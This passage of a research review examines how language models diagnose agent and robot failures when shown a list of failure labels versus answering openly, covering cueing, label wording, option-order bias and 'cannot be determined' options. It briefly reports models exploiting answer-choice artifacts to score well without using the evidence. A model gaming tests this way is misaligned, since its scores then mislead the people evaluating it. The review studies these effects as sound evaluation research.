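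Negative cueing requires another term. If a tempting label draws the model away from a share n of the causes it can produce unaided, the first k in the formula for P becomes k(1 − n). Leaving out n makes the estimate of r too low, because the losses offset some of the gains. To measure n, a tester has to compare the model's answers to each failure with and without the label list, as the Leiden researchers did with students, rather than compare only the two overall percentages.

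The losses can outweigh the gains. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in open and closed form, then asked them up to five times to review their earlier answers. One set of questions, DisambiguationQA, asks who an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The other, TinyTruthfulQA, consists of factual questions that invite popular misconceptions. With the plainest prompt, the six models averaged:

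| Questions | Format | First answer | After five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA | Open | 21% | 22% |
| DisambiguationQA | Closed | 37% | 38% |
| TinyTruthfulQA | Open | 73% | 73% |
| TinyTruthfulQA | Closed | 58% | 62% |

Showing options raised scores on the pronoun questions and lowered them on the misconception questions. The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered 52% of the TinyTruthfulQA questions truthfully in its own words but chose the right option on only 14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on that test, did slightly better with options. Printing a popular misconception next to the truth can mislead a weak model. Part of the difference may come from the marking, though. A judging model marked the open answers for truthfulness, and a vague reply may pass, whereas a closed answer had to match one letter.

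The reviews come closest to self-diagnosis, since the models were looking for faults in their own work. They made little difference in either format. Models often changed their open answers, but they spoiled correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones. They rarely changed a closed answer, whether it was right or wrong. With the plain prompt, the average open-format score rose by only about two points over the first two reviews of the pronoun questions and fell on the other questions, although Rahmani and colleagues describe rapid early gains in that format. The newest model they tested dates from early 2025, and they did not ask any model to explain what had gone wrong.

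The wrong labels in a failure taxonomy matter as much as the right one. "Misread the request" loosely fits almost any failure, so a model that would have described a corrupted tool result in its own words might pick that vaguer label from the list instead.

### Listed causes that models still miss

The robot study's models gained little from seeing the correct cause among the options. To test whether they could connect what they saw with the labels, Pathak and Krishna gave Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano a sentence stating the relevant fact about the scene, then asked the same multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose to 0.90 for Pixtral and 1.00 for Cosmos3-Nano. Both models could choose the right label once they were told the fact, so their difficulty was in getting it from the pictures.

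The pictures did contain evidence of what caused the detection failures. A simple image classifier trained on these episodes identified the cause 91% of the time, and 81% of the time from camera angles absent from its training data. For grasp failures, no image classifier did better than 0.55, but a classifier that read the robot's force sensors reached 0.99. When the models received the force readings as ten lines of text instead of the pictures, with the same three causes to choose from, Llama-3.2-11B rose from 0.314 to 0.543, and three others also passed the majority-class baseline. A low closed score can therefore mean that the model lacks evidence, in which case a longer or clearer list would not help.

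A second experiment raises doubts about the 0.90 and 1.00. Before naming a cause, the models could ask a scripted human helper one question. The helper named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a useless reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. When the replies used the same words as the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 0.788 on the episodes where it asked. The researchers then reran the final step with replies that gave the same information but shared no words with the options. Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.538, and Cosmos3-Nano's fell from 0.771 to 0.480. One model, told that only half of the object was visible, concluded that the instruction had used an unfamiliar name, even though "hidden by another object" was on the list.

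Two other models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Llama, lost only a few points, so the weakness is not universal. Cosmos3-Nano's perfect score when told the scene fact may partly reflect words shared between the sentence stating that fact and the label. The formula would count such a match as recognition. Agent traces contain many opportunities for these matches. For example, an error message containing "timeout" will lead a model to a label containing "timeout", whether or not the timeout mattered.

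Industrial fault-finding separates thinking of a cause from choosing it more cleanly. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (Muhammad, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which statistical software shortlists up to 15 suspicious sensors and a language model then ranks them. The chance that the true cause is ranked first is the chance that the software shortlists it multiplied by the chance that the model ranks it first if it is shortlisted. For faults at a water-treatment testbed, those chances were 0.67 and 0.32, giving an overall chance of 0.21.

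The researchers then reserved a place on every shortlist for the true cause. If the model had been as good with the added causes as with the others, its accuracy would have risen to about 0.32, but it reached only 0.23. On the 11 faults whose cause the software had missed, the model did not rank the true cause first in any of 33 attempts. When it was also given a short description of the plant, it did so in 6 of 33. The causes that were hard to find were also hard to recognise, because their sensors showed little unusual. If agent failures behave the same way, adding the right label will help least with obscure failures, which are the ones developers most need help with.

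### Larger comparisons in medicine

Tests on medical questions use much larger samples and newer models, although the models diagnose patients rather than their own failures. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 2,576 examination questions, with four options and then with none. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did worse without the options. The two models specialised in medicine dropped the most.

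With these averages, the formula divides the 82.3% into 50.9 points from answers the models produced unaided, 25.5 from answers they recognised and 5.9 from guesses. Guessing contributes far less than it did for the robot models because capable models guess on fewer questions. The recognition rate r is 0.52. If seeing the options also made the models miss one in ten of the questions they could answer unaided, r would be 0.66, so even a large study needs question-by-question data to estimate r precisely.

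Two other things could be inflating the recognition figure. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 questions, whereas Mee and colleagues had physicians screen theirs for ambiguity. The models may also have seen the questions in training. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, but they were still accurate on the ones they could not reconstruct, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation.

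*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested models on medical consultations. On the examination questions, models kept more than 60% of their closed score when the options were removed, so the paper's conclusion that most of their accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices is too strong for those questions. A gap between the two formats also doesn't show that a model exploited the options, because a doctor could score higher with a list by recognising a diagnosis on it and then checking it properly against the symptoms.

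The gap varies with the material, as it does for people. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of skin cases, the averages were 79.7% and 44.3%. Without options, the small model Qwen3-4B lost 54 points on those cases but only 17 on questions from an American licensing examination. On another set of skin cases, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.9% and 60.6%. The two models were therefore about 5 points apart with options and 24 points apart without. A perfect score with options is compatible with any value of k, because a model that recognises every cause doesn't need to think of one itself.

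Models are less likely to guess correctly from a longer list. *CaseScope* (2026) gives ten options for each pathology case, and the proprietary models chose correctly in 57.3% to 78.3% of cases. Without options, the same models named the exact disease in 30.3% to 60.6%. Blind guessing among ten options could add at most seven points to a score of 30.3%, so most of the difference must come from something else. One possible cause is strict marking, because a model that named a closely related disease got no credit for the exact one.

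### Frontier models and agent failures

It is uncertain how far the robot results apply to frontier models, because the six models in that study were small. In *F4R* (2026), GPT-5.5 analysed videos of 80 robot attempts using instructions written for the task. It matched the human annotators on both the earliest failing stage and the cause in 69 videos, and in five more on a second try. The six it never solved all involved a slight shift of the camera or a change in the lighting, similar to the smaller models' failures on dim scenes. A label list would also have much less room to improve on GPT-5.5's first-try accuracy of 86%.

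Frontier models can also suggest specific causes without being shown a list. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the models controlled a simulated robot in LIBERO, the simulator that Pathak and Krishna used, and wrote notes on their failed attempts. Gemini-4 Argon described the arm as stopping short of the requested position in 16% of its notes, compared with 42% for GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Claude Opus 5.5. The percentages count these descriptions whether or not they are correct, and they are not an estimate of k. The paper warns that the notes may misidentify the cause.

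Comparing scores on a benchmark's open and closed questions does not necessarily show the effect of a label list. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on videos of real robot failures. GPT-4o scored 40.9% when it chose among types of failure and 59.3% when it explained the reason in its own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.7% and 53.7%. These differences of more than ten points do not isolate the effect of the list, because the tasks and the scoring also differed. The closed question asked for a broad type, such as bad planning or a badly positioned gripper, while the open one asked for an explanation. Closed answers were marked right or wrong, while GPT-4o graded the open answers, including its own, for similarity, completeness and practical equivalence.

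Tests of software agents usually use the closed format, but having the labels does not guarantee a good score. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, GPT-5.1 had the failure taxonomy in its prompt and still named the right category for only 18% to 19% of agent failures. With ten categories, correcting for guessing reduces this to about 10%, which includes both the causes the model could have named without the list and those it recognised from it.

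A list can also include questions under its categories, as does the checklist that Barke and colleagues wrote for their diagnosing model. Under misinterpretation of tool output, for example, the questions are whether the agent had received relevant output before the failing step and whether it had drawn a conclusion from that output. These questions give the model a method for finding the cause, but the formula would count any resulting success as recognition.

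The nearest thing to a two-format test on a frontier agent's own work comes from Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. An agent running GPT-5 attempted 50 software repairs and stopped three times during each to review what it had done. The versions of the agent differed only in what guided the review:

| Guidance at each review | Repairs completed, out of 50 |
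|---|---|
| No review | 25 |
| Free-text reflection | 30 |
| A fixed list of 14 failure types | 34 |
| A list drawn from traces of similar repairs | 35 |

The agent completed five more repairs with free-text reflection, and adding a list of failure types raised the total by another four or five. With one run of 50 tasks per version, a difference of four could easily be chance. Nine repairs failed with every version of the agent. With free-text reflection, six of the nine failed mainly because the agent had not properly checked its work, compared with one under the fixed list. The list may have prompted the agent to run checks it would otherwise have skipped.

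In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 133 questions about documents. It got 69 right when it reviewed its work with a list and 59 without one. This points the same way, though chance would produce such a difference about one time in ten. The form of the feedback seems to matter less than its content. When Cemri and colleagues gave the same diagnosis as coded labels, a prose summary or raw extracts from the trace, the results were too close to tell apart.

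These experiments measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they correctly explained their failures. An agent that reads "skipped verification" on a list may run the tests, find the bug and fix it without working out why its first attempt failed.

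## What the wording of failure categories gives away

A model can sometimes choose the right label without using the trace. One label may be more specific than the others, or it may describe a failure so common that it is the best guess for any trace. Researchers have measured this effect on general knowledge tests by showing a model only the answer options, without the question.

### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

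Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer when shown only the options, not the question. They used each benchmark's own training set where one existed. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Options | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
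| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |

TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. The last column applies the examiners' correction for guessing described earlier.

Adding options to MMLU-Pro made blind guessing less successful, but the trained model's advantage over guessing grew from 14 points to 31. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell apart from the right answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) offers similar evidence. Of the datasets it tested, HellaSwag was the one where models did best without the question, and the only one where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones.

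These results show that the options are separable, meaning that something in their wording distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They do not show that a model relies on this difference when it can also see the question. Qwen3-4B needed training to find the difference. Before that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when asked to choose from the options. If a model that sees the questions scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, we cannot subtract 41 and conclude that it knows only 29% of the answers, because it may also know every answer that the options give away.

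A model can also do well without seeing the question by inferring it from the answer choices. This is the "abduction" in the title of the 2024 paper, and it takes some knowledge of the subject. In failure diagnosis, a model would do the equivalent by looking at six candidate causes, inferring what kind of task the agent was doing, and picking the most common cause of failure in such tasks.

### Why a fixed list is different

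Each exam question has its own options, so the right one can stand out every time, but a failure taxonomy usually supplies the same list for every failure. If a tester removes the trace and leaves only that list, the model gets the same prompt each time and cannot adapt its answer to the case. On average, its accuracy will then be no higher than the share of failures in the most common category. A fixed list alone therefore cannot provide the sort of clue that gave 83% on TruthfulQA.

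The wording can give away the answer when the list was written for one particular failure, like the six causes in the bank example. A tester who knows what happened tends to describe the true cause precisely and the others loosely. If the tester asks a model to write the wrong causes, they may also differ in style from the true one.

A fixed list can still help in other ways. The model may favour a common category, match a label to words in the trace, or match the trace to an example in the prompt.

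### Common categories

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 841 errors in 148 agent traces, using about 20 categories. Two categories, formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, account for 42% of the errors. A model that chose these two more often would do much better than blind guessing.

The most common failure also depends on the agent. In MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark by Bandi and colleagues, stopping too early accounts for 18.7% of all diagnosed failures, but the share is 42.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and only 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 most often fails by combining correct tool results wrongly, and o3 Pro by answering without calling any tool (40.1% of its failures). Always naming each agent's most common failure would be right about 24% of the time, averaged over the 20 models, compared with 9% for guessing at random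 among 11 categories. A benchmark-wide baseline can therefore be too low for a particular agent.

Frequent categories matter even more when a trace can have several labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies 3,211 debates in which several models discussed a question and ended with a wrong answer. It sorts the failures into six broad categories and 26 narrower ones. In 94.9% of the debates, the models failed to recover from an error or disagreement, so a labeller who always ticked that category would rarely be wrong.

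Measured against human labels, the study's automatic labelling system had an F1 score of 0.91 on the broad categories and 0.84 on the narrower ones. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system found. Based on the study's counts, a labeller who read none of the debates and ticked every broad category except communication failures for each one would score about 0.77. Ticking the best fixed set of narrower categories for every debate would score about 0.47. The 0.84 is therefore better evidence of diagnosis than the 0.91. The comparison is approximate because the counts come from automatic labels on all the debates, while the system's scores come from a sample of 200 that people labelled.

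Information about how an agent is built can also rule out labels. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several categories in one widely used taxonomy require agents to communicate with each other. If a model has the information that it is diagnosing a single agent, it can eliminate those categories before reading the trace.

### Labels that repeat the error message

Some of TRAIL's categories are standard names for software errors. "Rate Limiting", for example, means that a service refuses further requests because it has received too many. In one trace, the evidence for this label is an error message that begins "RateLimitError", so a simple text search could make the same diagnosis.

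At the other extreme are "context handling failures", where the agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. In one example, an agent was told to print no more than 500 characters but printed an entire file summary. No error message appears, so a model has to connect the instruction with something the agent did much later. Almost every model that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored an F1 of zero in this category, and the best scored 0.18.

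Such differences may have causes other than shared words. The models were moderately good at finding invented statements, which don't produce error messages either. Long traces were also harder in general, and some were too long for the models to read in full. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester could rename "Rate Limiting" to a phrase such as "the service declined further requests" and see whether accuracy falls. The robot study similarly reworded the helper's replies, and two models lost more than 20 points.

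Using the words of an error message is often good diagnosis, since the message is evidence. Whether it misleads, as in the earlier "timeout" example, depends on what the model is asked to find. TRAIL's annotators marked every error, an average of 5.7 per trace, so "Rate Limiting" would be a correct answer there even if the delay did no harm. If the model had to name one decisive cause, the same answer would be wrong, and the matching words would be a source of negative cueing.

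### Worked examples in the prompt

Definitions such as "faulty synthesis" are hard to apply without examples, so researchers often put some in the prompt. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured how much this helps. They asked OpenAI's o1 which of the 14 failure types in their taxonomy, MAST, appeared in each trace. Adding worked examples raised its agreement with human experts from 0.58 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

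With examples, o1 matched the experts on 94% of its decisions. Most failure types are absent from most traces, so a labeller can often be right just by answering "absent". An accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77 together imply that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance.

The examples may have taught o1 where one category ends and another begins, which is a legitimate use of examples. People need them too, and the annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) practised on labelled examples before they started work. But a model can also match a trace to an example because the two look alike.

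The MCP-Atlas prompt shows how this could happen. Its example of a malformed tool call is an agent that asks a MongoDB database for the column "revenue" when the column is called "Revenue_USD". In the benchmark, 98 of the 1,000 tasks require MongoDB. A judge that sees a bad MongoDB query may choose "malformed call" because the query resembles the example, even if the agent named the column correctly but applied the wrong filter. Taking the examples from tools and tasks that do not appear in the test would remove most of this risk. If accuracy then stayed the same, the original examples had probably been clarifying the definitions.

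### Testing the labels without the trace

A tester can measure the evidence-free baseline by deleting the trace, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and telling the model to choose a cause anyway. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, provides a prompt that can be adapted for this. The model must answer from the choices alone, using any strategy, and then guess the missing question. A second prompt is used to check whether the guess is close to the original. In a diagnosis test, the model could instead describe the failure it imagines occurred. If its description resembles the real failure, the rest of the prompt reveals too much about that failure.

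*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) calculated the probability a model assigned to each answer without seeing the question, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. On a well-designed test, this method should do little better than chance.

With a fixed taxonomy, deleting everything except the labels reveals only whether the model favours common categories. Restoring the evidence in stages reveals more:

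| What the model sees besides the labels | What a rise in accuracy at this stage suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model favours the common categories |
| The task and the agent's tools | Certain tasks make certain failures likely |
| Error messages, without the rest of the trace | Matching words are enough for some failures |
| The whole trace | The model uses evidence found elsewhere in the trace |

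If the normal prompt contains worked examples, the tester should run each stage with and without them.

A low result does not prove that the labels contain no clues, because a model may miss clues that it could learn to use. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag cleaned to make it harder to answer without the question. Models that were only prompted did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. A stricter test would train a simple classifier on the task descriptions and labels from one set of failures and score it on another, but few collections of agent failures are large enough for that.

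Subtracting the evidence-free baseline from the full score does not give the share of failures that the model diagnosed. Suppose 43% of an agent's failures are early stops, and a model scores 43% without the trace and 60% with it. The model might correctly label 60% of the failures in every category. Or it might answer "stopped early" by default, and get all the early stops right but only 30% of the rest. The overall score is the same in both cases, so testers should also report accuracy for each category.

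They could also use the same number of failures from each category, which would reduce the expected baseline for a fixed list to the level of blind guessing. MCP-Atlas is large enough for this. Its rarest category has roughly 117 of the 6,900 diagnosed failures, so a balanced test could include nearly 1,300 failures. TRAIL is too small, because many of its categories have only a few examples.

The same check applies to locating a failure. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) scores this on TRAIL as the fraction of the steps a model names that annotators also marked. Annotators found errors in 575 of the 1,987 steps, so naming steps at random would score about 29%.

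### Who makes the diagnosis, and what they see

Most studies that use these taxonomies do not test self-diagnosis, because a different model reads the trace. The main exception is AdaMAST, which Cemri and colleagues used in the software-repair experiment described earlier. It builds a failure taxonomy from the traces of one agent system.

| Taxonomy or study | Who diagnoses | What the diagnoser sees |
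|---|---|---|
| MAST | Another model | Trace, definitions and worked examples |
| TRAIL | Other models | Trace and categories |
| MCP-Atlas | A separate judge model | Trace, definitions, examples, a reference solution and the scorer's comments |
| Debate study | Other models | The whole debate and the categories |
| AdaMAST, while an agent is working | The agent itself | Its own recent trace and the categories |

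TRAIL came close to testing a model on its own failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the software-repair traces and was also tested as a diagnoser, but those traces were too long for it to process. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the category and location of 18% of errors on web research tasks and 5% on software repairs. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

Besides the list of labels, the judge in MCP-Atlas sees a sequence of tool calls that would have solved the task, the facts that the answer should have contained, and another judge's explanation of which facts were missing. If the other judge writes that the answer covers only one of two requested dates, the first judge already has most of the evidence it needs to choose "stopped early". Bandi and colleagues include the reference solution because a judge needs to know what evidence was available, and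 they tell the judge not to penalise other valid routes. That makes sense for sorting thousands of failures, but an agent at work has no reference solution, so the judge's success would be weak evidence that the agent could diagnose itself. An evidence-free baseline for this judge would have to remove the reference solution and the other judge's explanation as well as the trace.

### Broad and narrow categories

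A narrow category is harder to guess than a broad one, but it can reveal more. In the bank example, the agent would learn little from "tool problem", whereas "received corrupted data from a tool" gives it half of the diagnosis.

In the debate study, Pitre and colleagues gave several models complete debates and asked them to assign the labels directly. The models could sometimes identify broad categories, but their results were uneven and especially weak on the narrower ones, even though they were shown the labels. The narrower categories often depend on whether a later reply really repaired an earlier mistake, which a model cannot learn from the label. The study's own system did better by first summarising each debate and describing its failures in short phrases, then matching those phrases to categories. It also differed from the direct method in other ways, so the order of the steps may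 not explain the whole improvement.

People also find narrow categories harder to agree on. Three annotators labelled each of 200 debates, and the average overlap between their sets of labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrower ones, where 1 means identical sets. *Repair or Resample?* merged MAST's types into four, but its three annotators still disagreed about which one was primary, with a kappa of only 0.62. This disagreement makes a model's score less meaningful, since the model may lose marks for a choice that a competent person would also have made.

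Automatic judges have the same difficulty. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same final answers, correct answers and failure definitions, and the judges disagreed about the detailed causes. For *Ask Your Advisor*, people checked 40 of an automatic judge's labels and agreed with 35. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 74% to 95%.

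A label can also describe a trace correctly without explaining why it failed. Pitre and colleagues found reasoning errors in 35% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones. By contrast, in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, models persisted with a wrong interpretation after someone had corrected it.

### Categories drawn from a system's own traces

Models agree with experts more when they label failures with AdaMAST's categories than with a set written by hand. Cemri and colleagues asked matched panels of models to label TRAIL traces, using either TRAIL's own categories or ones that AdaMAST had derived from traces. Agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure, again measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. This is surprising because the experts had used TRAIL's categories themselves. One possible reason is that AdaMAST revises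 categories that its panel of models cannot apply consistently.

The derived categories are also highly specific. Lists for six domains had an average overlap of only 0.14. One category, from a system that solves math problems, describes a coordinator that combines conflicting answers from several branches.

That detail helps an engineer repair the system, but it complicates a test of diagnosis because the list summarises how this particular system usually fails. A model that chooses the right code may be using that summary as well as the trace. The higher agreement could come from clearer categories, stronger hints, or both. Testers can limit the hints by deriving the categories from one set of traces and testing on another, though the model would still learn from the list which failures to expect.

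The same issue arises when an agent reviews its own trace with such a list, as in the software-repair experiment. In another test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 70.7% of its tasks with AdaMAST's list and 64.0% without it. This result supports giving agents such lists, but it does not show that the agent could have thought of the mistakes without the list.

### Explanations first, categories afterwards

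Some researchers avoid showing labels to whoever reads the evidence. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain each wrong answer and give the first major error a short label in its own words. They then had a model group about 7,000 of these labels, drawn from 83 models and 35 datasets, into 17 categories. The second most common category was leaving out something the question required. The researchers say existing taxonomies rarely mention this error, so a fixed list based on earlier work might have missed it.

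The explaining model worked without labels, but it had the reference answer, where one existed, and correct answers from other models. It was also explaining other models' errors, so its success doesn't show how well a model could explain its own mistake without a list of labels or an answer key.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on the traces of agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. After experts had marked the faulty passages, three models explained in their own words what was wrong with each, and the researchers grouped these explanations into 18 categories. The models they later tested had to find the faulty passages from the question and the trace. These models were not shown the categories, so they could not benefit from the wording. However, the test measures only whether a model can locate an error,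 not whether it can explain it.

Pitre and colleagues asked human annotators to describe what had gone wrong in a debate before seeing the taxonomy, and then to label it using the taxonomy. Of the errors they described freely, 93.4% fitted one of the narrower categories and 98.1% fitted a broad one. The researchers use this to show that the taxonomy covers what people notice. The same design could also measure cueing, by counting the errors that annotators reported only after seeing the taxonomy.

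### Failures that fit no category

The remaining 6.6% of errors in that experiment had no narrow category. Labelling rules determine how such failures are recorded. The MCP-Atlas judge must choose one of the 11 categories, so the published percentages always add up to 100 and don't show how many failures fit poorly. The judge can report low confidence, but it does so for any ambiguous trace, including one whose true cause is on the list.

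*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which pressure to agree drew a group of agents towards a midpoint as they estimated the probability of an event. No single MAST category covers this, so the paper names the closest one, in which agents settle on different interpretations of the same target. A reader who saw only that category would probably think the agents had diverged, when they had in fact converged too readily.

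A list based on few traces is likely to have more of these gaps. Pitre and colleagues drew random samples from their debates to see how many of their final categories each sample would have revealed. Fifty debates were enough to find all six broad categories but only 81% of the narrower ones. Two hundred revealed 92%, and it took 2,000 to reach 99%. MAST came from about 150 traces of a different kind, so these percentages may not apply to it. Its creators do not claim that it covers every failure. Rare failures can also be serious. Deshpande and colleagues warn that failures of outside services, though uncommon in their data, can be catastrophic and hard to recover from.

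For one of its datasets, *Diagnosing with Insights* took successful agent runs and inserted a failure from one of its ten categories into each. Every failure in the dataset therefore has a correct label, which makes scoring easy. But failures outside the test may not fit any of the categories, and a model's score on such a dataset cannot show how it would handle a failure that nobody had anticipated.

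The alternative is to let the labeller reject the whole list and then study the cases where it does. AdaMAST can add codes for failures that its existing codes do not cover. In its early stages, Pitre and colleagues' system could mark a description as "unmapped", and they used groups of these descriptions to find new categories. In the final stage, which divided the largest categories further, the prompt prohibited "unmapped", "unknown" and "other", so every description received a label whether or not it fitted.

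## Label order and the option to say "cannot be determined"

A label such as "unmapped" or "cannot be determined" lets a model reject all the other labels. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, some models picked such a label mainly because of its position in the list, so picking it does not always mean that a model weighed the evidence and found too little.

Pathak and Krishna gave three models the same robot failures with the refusal option at the end of the list and again with it at the start. In each place they tried three wordings, including "insufficient evidence to identify the cause". The table shows how often each model declined to name a cause, with ranges across the wordings:

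| Model | Failures | Refusal option last | Refusal option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Grasp | 100% | 3–6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Detection | 78% | 0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Grasp | 100% | 100% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Detection | 89–97% | 3–25% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Grasp | 100% | 97–100% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Detection | 97–100% | 61–92% |

Qwen looks cautious in the first column of results and reckless in the second because its answers depended on where the refusal option was listed. Refusing was clearly ahead in probability when it was listed last. When it was listed first, it was clearly behind, and Qwen chose whichever label was second on 33 of 35 grasp failures.

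The extra answers did not reflect better diagnosis, since accuracy stayed at or below the majority-class baseline in every arrangement. When Qwen and Cosmos-Reason2 refused, the cause they ranked highest was right about as often as their answers when they had to choose, and no more often than the baseline, so the refusals were not replacing better diagnoses.

Both Cosmos models kept answering "cannot be determined" for grasp failures, regardless of where that option appeared in the list. This could be reasonable, because camera frames show little about grip strength, weight or friction. But Cosmos3-Nano also gave that answer for most detection failures, even though a simple classifier could usually identify their causes from the images.

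When "cannot be determined" was listed first, Cosmos-Reason2 chose it for every grasp failure but for at most a quarter of detection failures, as a model would if it could tell which pictures were informative. Pathak and Krishna nevertheless conclude that no model's willingness to answer depended on whether the cause was recoverable. In support of their conclusion, the difference nearly vanished when the option was moved to the end, and the model still diagnosed detection failures poorly. The two kinds of failure also came with different lists of causes, so the model may have been responding to the labels rather than to the pictures.

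### Position, symbol and willingness to abstain

A model may tend to choose a certain position in the list, a symbol such as "A", or the option to abstain. Any of these tendencies could explain a single answer. For example, Qwen tended to choose the second option, but the list was lettered, so it could have been choosing the letter B rather than the second position.

Reordering the options cannot separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter, because the second option is always labeled B. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which put the correct answer in each of four lettered positions. To separate the two effects, a tester has to change the symbols while keeping the options in the same order.

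In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the answer options to questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, labelled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time with all three sets of labels, so it was avoiding the first position rather than the letter A. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which ranged from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position. Layout may matter less in a normal test, where models can also see the question.

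In earlier research, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured particular option letters. They traced this bias mainly to the letters' tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *GYROval* (2026) also attributes the bias to the tokens. It describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as still disputed.

The symbols that label the options can also affect a score, independently of order. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images, using 48 combinations of symbols, punctuation and separators and rotating the options to control for order. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, and one older model moved from second-lowest to first in the ranking on one dataset. This happens partly because some models process "(A" as a single token,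 so they never receive the letter A as a separate token.

A model may also know the answer but give the wrong letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply that named option C and then quoted the text of option B. The paper cites Robinson and colleagues (2023) as showing that models struggle to connect letters to options, and Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) as showing that reordering the options can change which model ranks first.

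### Accuracy and stability are different things

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example of an answer that depends on the order of the options. They asked the small model Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and it correctly answered A. It still answered A when they rotated the options to put each of the other three in that position. A test that used only the original order would have marked the model right.

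A question "flips" if the content of the model's answer changes when the options rotate, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured it for four fairly small models on 1,140 MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
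| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

Improving a model's flip rate does not necessarily improve its accuracy, or vice versa. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer before seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, its flip rate fell by 7.6 points but its accuracy hardly changed. When Llama reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but it still flipped on more than half the questions. Reasoning did make Llama's accuracy depend much less on the position of the right answer. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

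Counting how often a model picks each letter does not show how often the order of the options changes its choice. Suppose a tester rotates four options through every position and finds that 40% of a model's answers are A, instead of the expected 25%. The model might answer A every time on a fifth of the questions and ignore order on the rest. Or its choice might change with the order, or "flip", on four-fifths of the questions, with A making up about 44% of its answers to those. Ok and colleagues prove that, with balanced rotations, the unevenness of the letter counts equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the letter counts on the questions that flip. They recommend reporting both factors along with accuracy.

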